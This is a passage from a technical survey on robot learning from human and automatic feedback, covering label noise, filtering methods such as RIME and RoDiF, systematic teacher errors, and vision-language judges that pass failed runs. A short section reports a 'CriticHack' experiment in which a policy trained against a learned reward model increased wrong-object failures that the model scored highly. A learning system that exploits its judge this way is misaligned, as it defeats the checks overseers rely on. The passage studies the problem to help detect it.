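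In their method, FPL, a person watches two complete runs side by side and, for each quality, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene, says which run was better or that they were equal. In the toast task, people chose the qualities themselves and gave about 1,477 answers on 295 pairs of runs, using 41 different names for the qualities. In the other three real-robot tasks, the researchers fixed the list of qualities in advance.

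The reward model takes a video and the name of a quality, and learns to score the video on that quality using the Bradley–Terry model. The policy then learns to reproduce recorded runs, with all of their scores as extra inputs. When the robot works on its own, the user asks for high scores on the desired qualities. RECAP, described earlier, also conditions the policy on a judgement, but uses only one mark for each sequence of actions.

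The table compares FPL with policies trained the same way on a single overall preference. One version used the same number of pairs as FPL. The other was meant to use the same number of answers, so it needed many more pairs. The figures are success rates from 20 trials per method.

| Task | FPL | One preference, same pairs | One preference, more pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 64% | 77% |
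| Plate toast | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% |

The cube task favours FPL by design because each bowl is one of the qualities, so the user can tell the policy which bowl to aim for. Without that task, FPL still averages 73 percent, compared with 39 percent for the better of the other versions. The evidence from simulation is mixed. On a task of putting two objects away in the right order, FPL succeeded 84 percent of the time and the single preference 79 percent, but that difference could be due to chance. In another task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. FPL combined the two qualities and placed the nut on the right peg in about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for the single preference.

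How the policy uses the scores also matters. When Torne and colleagues averaged FPL's scores into one number and used it to weight the recorded actions, success at putting the objects away fell to 18 percent, far below the rate for the single preference when the policy took scores as inputs. Detailed feedback therefore helps little if the training method can't use it.

FPL needs only two values, since each answer favours one run or the other and the researchers discard ties. Its advantage comes from asking more questions, and these can change as the robot improves. In the shorts-folding task, people first judged whether the robot had made each fold at all, and later paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment.

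### Matching the teacher's time

Answering several questions about one pair of videos saves viewing time. Torne and colleagues report that each overall preference took about 1.85 times as long to give as each preference in FPL. The single-preference version with the same pairs therefore took less of the teacher's time than FPL, and the single-preference version with more pairs took more. FPL beat both on all four real tasks, so it would probably also beat a single-preference version given exactly the same time.

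The shorts task comes closest to a direct test. FPL used 2,390 answers, ten for each of 239 pairs, and the researchers considered it too expensive to collect that many single preferences. They collected 1,336 instead, which still took longer in total than FPL's answers. If each single preference took 1.85 times as long as an FPL answer, which was the average ratio, the total would be only about 3 percent longer. With nearly equal time, FPL succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and the single preference in 6, a difference that could be due to chance.

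The button-pressing study compares ratings with binary labels for nearly equal labelling time, since both groups judged 200 clips in about half an hour. Ratings gave better results, but only with STEADY.

Teachers can save even more viewing time by commenting on one run instead of comparing two. Bıyık reports that learning from comments such as a request for larger slices was almost twice as fast, in real time, as learning from pairwise comparisons. The robot also learns from the comment which quality the person cares about, which is some of the detail that FPL obtains by asking.

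## What happens when the labels are wrong

More informative feedback helps only if it is correct. People misjudge distances, press the wrong button and lose concentration, and programs that grade robot videos also make errors. The simplest model of these errors assumes that each label independently has a fixed probability e, called the flip rate, of being the opposite of the correct one.

### The price of random flips

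Suppose "good" counts as +1, "bad" counts as −1, and each label is wrong with probability e. A good action receives +1 with probability 1 − e and −1 with probability e, so its average label is 1 − 2e. A bad action's average is −(1 − 2e). The good action has the higher average as long as e is below 0.5, but the gap between the two shrinks as e rises.

The robot has to detect that gap despite random variation in the labels. An average of n labels is typically off by about 1/√n, so if the gap shrinks to a fraction 1 − 2e of its former size, the robot needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect it as reliably. The last column of the table shows how many labels a single action needs for a majority vote to be right about 95 percent of the time.

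| Flip rate | Average label of a good action | Labels relative to no flips | Votes on one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | about 65 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

At a flip rate of 0.3, the vote takes 15 labels, well over the formula's 6.25, because a faultless teacher needs to give only one. The formula fits better when the labels would vary even without flips, for example because the teacher is inconsistent about close calls.

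Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, ran this experiment with a simulated teacher who labelled every action correct or wrong. In one task a two-handed robot sorted objects, and in the other a robot found its way through a maze. The table shows the number of steps by which the robot had learned the task in 99 percent of 1,000 training sessions.

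| Flip rate | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 503 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 892 | 871 |
| 0.3 | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 0.5 | never | never |

At a flip rate of 0.3, learning took 8 times as long as with a fully consistent teacher in one task and 14 times as long in the other. Both figures are above 6.25, as one would expect with that baseline.

In another version, the teacher also made gestures that stood for actions, and the robot had to work out what each one meant. This helped a great deal. At a flip rate of 0.3, the robot needed only 643 steps for sorting and 135 for the maze. Because the same gesture applies in many states, the robot could pool the labels from all of them so that the errors cancelled out. The gestures themselves were always correct, though. Adding the task's own reward instead of the gestures made little difference.

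### Finding the wrong labels

Collecting many times more labels is often impractical, so several methods try to identify the wrong ones. To detect a wrong label, the robot must already have some estimate of the right answer, and the methods differ in where that estimate comes from.

Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, begin with a few dozen correct labels. They train a classifier on these to predict the teacher's label for any action in any state. The robot then handles each batch of new feedback as follows:

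1. Compute the classifier's loss on every label, which is high when the classifier expected the opposite.
2. Keep the labels with the lowest loss. If the flip rate is 30 percent, keep 70 percent of them.
3. Reverse some of the labels with the highest loss. A label has only two values, so the opposite of a wrong one must be right.
4. Train the policy on the result with Deep COACH, and train the classifier on it too.

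The designer has to know the flip rate to carry out step 2.

The tests used a scripted teacher and three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, finding a key to unlock a door, and landing a spacecraft. With unlimited labels, Deep COACH on its own learned to balance the pole even with 40 percent of the labels flipped, though slowly. When labels were limited, its performance deteriorated and it lost some of what it had learned. CANDERE-COACH did better than Deep COACH on all three tasks with 30 percent of the labels flipped. At 40 percent it still did better, but its results on the pole task were unstable and its average landing score fell short of the threshold for success.

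The classifier has to keep learning along with the robot. When Li and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels on the pole task and kept updating the classifier, the share of correct labels after filtering rose to about 95 percent. When they froze the classifier, the share fell over time, because the agent moved into situations unlike those in the first few dozen labels. The method still worked when 10 or 20 percent of those first labels were wrong, but began to fail at 30 percent.

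The method also assumes that each action in each state has one correct label that never changes. This conflicts with COACH, in which a teacher may call a high carry (H) "good" while the robot still tilts the cup and "bad" once the robot usually carries it low and level (L). The filter could treat the teacher's new labels as flipped and reverse them.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does not require clean labels or a known flip rate. It adds a filter to PEBBLE, the method described earlier that fits a reward model to comparisons, and uses the reward model to spot wrong labels. The filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions.

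Suppose the model's loss on correctly labelled pairs is never above ρ. It then gives the correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ). A flipped label names the other answer, which has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so its loss is at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.1, every flipped label has a loss of at least 2.35, and a threshold between the two values separates flipped labels from correct ones perfectly. In real data, a correct label can also have a high loss when the robot starts behaving in a new way. RIME therefore adds a margin to the threshold, wide at first and narrower later, and discards most labels whose loss is above it. If the model gives a label a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and keeps it.

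Loss does not distinguish right labels from wrong ones when a comparison is close. If the reward model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, both labels have a loss of 0.69. The filter is also weakest at the start of training, when the reward model has learned nothing. Cheng and colleagues therefore pretrain the reward model to predict PEBBLE's exploration bonus. Without this step, the score on a walking task with 30 percent of labels flipped fell from 741 to 457.

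The next table compares RIME with plain PEBBLE and with a simpler filter that drops high-loss labels, gradually raising the share it drops to 30 percent. A program supplied the comparisons and flipped 30 percent of them. The first two columns are scores, and the last two are success rates.

| Method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
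| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE with the simpler filter | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Much of the benefit comes simply from dropping suspicious labels. The simpler filter nearly matched RIME on two of the four tasks, although its 30 percent limit happened to equal the true share of flipped labels. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points for RIME's success rate at hammering.

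RIME still needs more labels as errors become more common. With 10,000 comparisons, its success rate at pressing the button was 99.9 percent at a flip rate of 0.1 and 38.8 percent at 0.3. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the success rate at 0.3 to 80.0 percent. The hammering result in the table took 80,000 comparisons. Labeling them would take a person 67 to 111 hours, at the three to five seconds per pair that people needed in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

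### Letting policies lose some votes

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) fine-tunes diffusion policies without trying to identify the wrong labels. The exact probability of a diffusion policy's finished movement is hard to calculate, so RoDiF counts every noise-removal step as part of the robot's action. Each step follows a normal distribution with a known mean and spread, so its probability is easy to compute, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain. The method can then raise the probability of preferred movements without a reward model. It also assumes that every step of a preferred run is better than the matching step of the rejected run, which is a crude way to assign credit to individual steps.

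In RoDiF, Vatsa and colleagues treat each comparison as a vote for every policy that agrees with it. If a policy had to agree with every label, a single wrong label could rule out the right policy. RoDiF instead accepts any policy that gets at least a fraction 1 − γ of the votes. If three of ten comparisons are wrong and γ is 0.3, a policy needs seven votes, and the right policy gets exactly seven. As long as γ is at least the true share of wrong labels, the right policy always passes, no matter which labels are wrong. The training loss replaces the yes-or-no votes with smooth approximations so that the network can learn from their gradients.

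RoDiF was tested on five simulated manipulation tasks that the robot could do in more than one way, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. The table shows how often the robot did the task in the preferred way.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
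| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

Wrong labels did little harm on the first two tasks. On the other three, fine-tuning gained roughly 40 percent less when 30 percent of the labels were wrong. On the obstacle task with 20 percent wrong labels, RoDiF reached 86 percent, while the best of three other preference methods reached 70 percent.

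Using the method doesn't require knowing how the errors arise, but it does require choosing a sensible γ. For the first two tasks, Vatsa and colleagues chose γ using the true share of wrong labels. For the other three, they kept it at 0.45 throughout, which is better evidence that the method can work when that share is unknown. When they varied γ on the obstacle task, it had to match or slightly exceed the true share, and 0.8 was too permissive for the robot to learn much.

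The labeling method also helped. A program paired every run of the preferred kind with every run of the other kind, then reversed the labels on a random portion of the pairs. Each run thus appeared in many pairs, most of them labeled correctly. A person who mistook one run for the other kind, by contrast, would probably mislabel all of its pairs.

### Checking the teacher against a reward

Many tasks allow a simple reward for the final outcome, such as 100 points for a successful grasp, even if scoring each movement is too hard. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz use such a reward to check the teacher's feedback. Their method, REPaIR, keeps a separate level of trust for each combination of state, action and label, because a teacher may be reliable in most situations and wrong in a few.

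After each run, the robot records, for every action it took, the highest total reward of any run in which that action received the same label. It then rescales these totals so that the lowest recorded total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled value is the trust in a "good" label, and the trust in a "bad" label is 1 minus that value.

Suppose the totals range from 0 to 100 and the best run with a tilted carry (T) scored 20. A "good" for T then has a trust of 0.2 and a "bad" has a trust of 0.8. With the thresholds that the researchers used for policy shaping, the robot keeps labels with a trust of at least 0.35, reverses those at 0.05 or less and ignores the rest, so it would ignore the "good" and keep the "bad". Using the best run protects a harmless action from blame for a failure that something else caused, but it also lets a mistaken "good" gain trust if the robot recovers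 from the action.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues simulated a robot that had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The teacher was always right in some states and always wrong in the rest, which is harder to handle than random errors because asking again gives the same wrong answer. They compared policy shaping plus REPaIR with policy shaping alone at ten fixed levels of trust in the teacher. REPaIR did better than all ten when the teacher was right in 40 percent of states, but when the teacher was always right, it did better than six and worse than three.

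REPaIR beat a robot that learned only from the reward, but only when the teacher was right in at least 60 percent of states. When the feedback was perfect, REPaIR often reduced the performance of the two versions of TAMER tested.

Another experiment tested REPaIR on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. A vision system gave the feedback by checking whether the gripper had moved closer to the cup. In a quarter of the positions the gripper hid the cup completely, so the system could label a correct movement as wrong every time. The version with REPaIR had the highest average score, but with five runs per method the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

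### Errors that repeat

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes that errors are independent, but a teacher's mistakes often have a cause that persists from one label to the next, such as a poor view.

Suppose the teacher wants the low carry, L, but sits where the high carry, H, looks low. The teacher approves H every time, rejects T every time, and approves L 90 percent of the time, rejecting it otherwise by mistake. The average labels are +1 for H, +0.8 for L and −1 for T. A robot that picks the action with the highest average will carry the cup high.

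More labels make this worse. After ten labels for each carry, there is a 35 percent chance that L also has a perfect record and ties with H. After 100 labels each, the chance is about 0.003 percent. If the robot tries the three carries equally often, 37 percent of this teacher's labels are wrong. Random flips at the same rate would leave L in the lead, and the robot could make up for them with about 14 times as many labels as usual. So the error rate alone doesn't determine whether the robot can learn the task.

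Filters don't help with such a teacher either, because they detect labels that contradict a pattern, and the approvals of H are perfectly consistent. CANDERE-COACH would catch these approvals only if its clean starting labels covered high carries, and REPaIR would catch them only if the reward depended on the cup's height.

Most experiments on wrong labels nevertheless use random flips. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a wider set of simulated teachers for comparing segments. One always picks the segment with the higher total reward, and the other five each depart from it in a single way:

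- One chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
- One gives the opposite answer 10 percent of the time.
- One skips the question if both segments are poor.
- One declares a tie if the segments are close.
- One is short-sighted and gives later steps more weight. A step 20 steps before the end counts only 12 percent as much as the last one.

In tests, PEBBLE and an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues did fairly well with a faultless teacher and with teachers who skipped questions or declared ties. Both algorithms often did poorly with two teachers who gave wrong answers at random. On the four-legged walking task, skipped questions and ties led to better results than forced choices, so an unsure teacher may do better to skip the question or declare a tie than to guess.

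Only the short-sighted teacher has a systematic fault. When Cheng and colleagues later tested PEBBLE with this teacher on four tasks, the score clearly fell on only one, probably because the end of a clip of steady walking looks much like the beginning. A short-sighted teacher would do more damage in a task where the robot grips a cup badly at the start of a clip and carries it smoothly at the end. None of the simulated teachers gets tired or changes its standard during training.

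Studies of people suggest that their labeling errors are a mixture of random and systematic ones. In the button-pressing study of Yu and colleagues, people gave a repeated clip the same binary label 76.3 percent of the time. If the disagreements came from independent random flips, about 14 percent of labels would be flipped. But this test misses systematic errors, because a person who makes the same mistake both times still labels the clip consistently.

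Cheng and colleagues recruited five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students' 100 comparisons disagreed with a hand-written reward function nearly 40 percent of the time. With RIME, the robot still learned to do several backflips in a row, and it did much better than with PEBBLE. If 40 percent of the labels had been flipped at random, the 100 comparisons would have been only about as useful as four correct ones, so these disagreements were probably not random. The students may have disagreed with the reward function mainly about pairs of similar quality, where a wrong answer does little harm. The reward function may also have been a poor measure of a good backflip.

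### Labels from brain signals

A robot can also get feedback without asking for it, because when people notice an error, their brain activity changes in a way that scalp electrodes can detect. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used this signal to teach a robot which action to take in response to each of a person's gestures. With seven people and a simulated robot, the decoder that detected the signal had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions) of 91 percent. That was enough for the robot to learn the gestures and the matching actions. The researchers then repeated the test with a real robot.

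If a decoder has a balanced accuracy of b, the gap between the average labels of good and bad actions shrinks to 2b − 1 times its full size, even if the decoder mislabels good and bad actions at different rates. At 91 percent, the gap shrinks to 0.82 of its full size, so the robot would need about 1.5 times as many labels if the errors were random.

Other decoders are less accurate. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a system that learned to read intended hand movements from brain activity, using feedback from a second decoder. Over four sessions, the system's accuracy rose from chance towards that of the second decoder, which was 68.8 percent for control participants and 64.2 percent for people with spinal cord injuries. With enough feedback, a system should be able to become more accurate than the decoder that trains it if the decoder's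 errors are independent, because they cancel out. Either four sessions were too few or the second decoder kept making the same errors.

Even a perfect decoder could detect only what the person noticed. In the cup example, the teacher with the poor view would show no sign of surprise when the robot carried the cup high. The evidence also comes from controlled conditions. The review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* found 13 relevant studies from a nine-year period, all conducted in laboratories.

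### Automatic judges that pass failures

Many robots now get their labels from vision-language models, which judge from a recording whether the robot succeeded. OGPO, described earlier, uses one to judge segments of failed runs. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77 percent. By the arithmetic above, if the errors were random, training would need 3.4 times as many labels. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts are really in contact, no judge exceeded 60 percent, so training would need at least 25 times as many. *FailBench* did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so newer judges may score higher.

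These errors are systematic, though. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the models tended to label unclear cases as successes, and that longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the image to the area that shows the outcome raised the best model's score by about 2.4 points. Models that other researchers had trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

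*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, also reports failures being labeled as successes. In one system, the judge passed 61 of 101 failed runs. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time, and a judge passes all of its successes and 60 percent of its failures. About 38 percent of the runs labeled successful are then failures, and a robot that imitates those runs learns from the failures as if they were good examples. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies how to detect such runs afterwards. In simulation, a robot's joint readings revealed almost all failed transfers of an object but only some failed insertions, so camera images were also needed to detect failed insertions.

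Judges can also miss successes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a model built for robotics that gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer. The same model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was meant to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above the towel.

Training a judge on the kind of data it will assess can make it far more accurate. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 124,000 simulated runs, about 70 percent of them failures. On their test set, existing reward models had balanced accuracies between 51 and 71 percent, while the models they trained reached about 98 percent. The test runs came from the same simulated tasks as the training runs, and *FailBench* suggests that this accuracy may not carry over to other robots and tasks.

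Training also changes which of a reward model's errors matter, because the robot can learn to produce failures that the model scores highly. The survey describes an experiment called CriticHack in which this happened. Training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 points but also raised the rate of handling the wrong object by 10.9 points. With the simulator's own success signal as the reward, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

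A judge can miss a larger share of failures even if the robot never trains on its verdicts. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm place a cube in a tray while a vision-language model judged the final image from a low camera. In a typical failure, the arm kept holding the cube above the tray floor. In a separate test, the judge rejected all 160 cases in which the cube was above the tray's rim. When the cube was below the rim, the rim could hide the gap between the cube and the tray floor, and the judge wrongly passed 148 of 160 cases.

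The researchers trained the robot only on runs that the simulator confirmed as successes. The table compares this robot with an untrained one over 20 repetitions.

| Measure | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Runs that ended with the cube held up and passed the judge | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Share of held-cube failures that passed the judge | 31.1% | 50.0% |

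Training made undetected failures rarer overall, but the failures that remained were harder to detect, so an error rate measured on early runs can be badly out of date later. The size of the shift depends on the training method. In this experiment, refitting the robot's controller to all its runs, good and bad, had already raised the last figure to 41.4 percent. Guan and colleagues recommend checking the judge on failures from the current policy, including some that nearly succeeded.

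### Which guarantees survive

Many of the guarantees in earlier sections still hold when a teacher makes the same mistake every time, but they are weaker than they seem. The Banditron's bound holds for any sequence of labels because it counts mistakes against those labels. If the teacher treats H as the correct carry, a robot that always chooses H makes no mistakes by this count. Confidit's noise model assumes a truthful teacher, so Confidit would learn how often this teacher approves each carry.

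The bound for coactive learning also remains true, but a constant error keeps the average slack from shrinking, so the bound levels off above zero.

COACH's guarantee still holds when labels are flipped at random at a constant rate e. The flips multiply the average signal by 1 − 2e, which makes the steps smaller without changing their direction. The guarantee no longer applies if the trainer approves action H regardless of its advantage, because this changes the direction of the steps. The halving algorithm described with the Banditron is even more sensitive to errors, since one mistaken "wrong" permanently removes the best rule from its list.

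Bayesian methods depend on their formula for how teachers err. Assuming a less reliable teacher, as Cui and Niekum did, makes the robot slower to reach a conclusion, but the robot still reaches the wrong one if every label for H is "good".

RoDiF's voting rule comes closest to a guarantee against systematic error, because it requires only a limit on the share of wrong labels, whatever their pattern. But it guarantees only that the right policy will be among those it accepts. Suppose the teacher with the poor view makes ten comparisons, correctly preferring L to T in seven and wrongly preferring H to L in three. With γ at 0.3, a policy must agree with at least seven comparisons to pass. A policy with the correct ranking, L then H then T, agrees with seven and passes, but one with the wrong ranking, H then L then T, agrees with all ten and also passes. Someone with a better view would have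 to add four correct comparisons of L with H before the correct ranking agreed with more comparisons than the wrong one.
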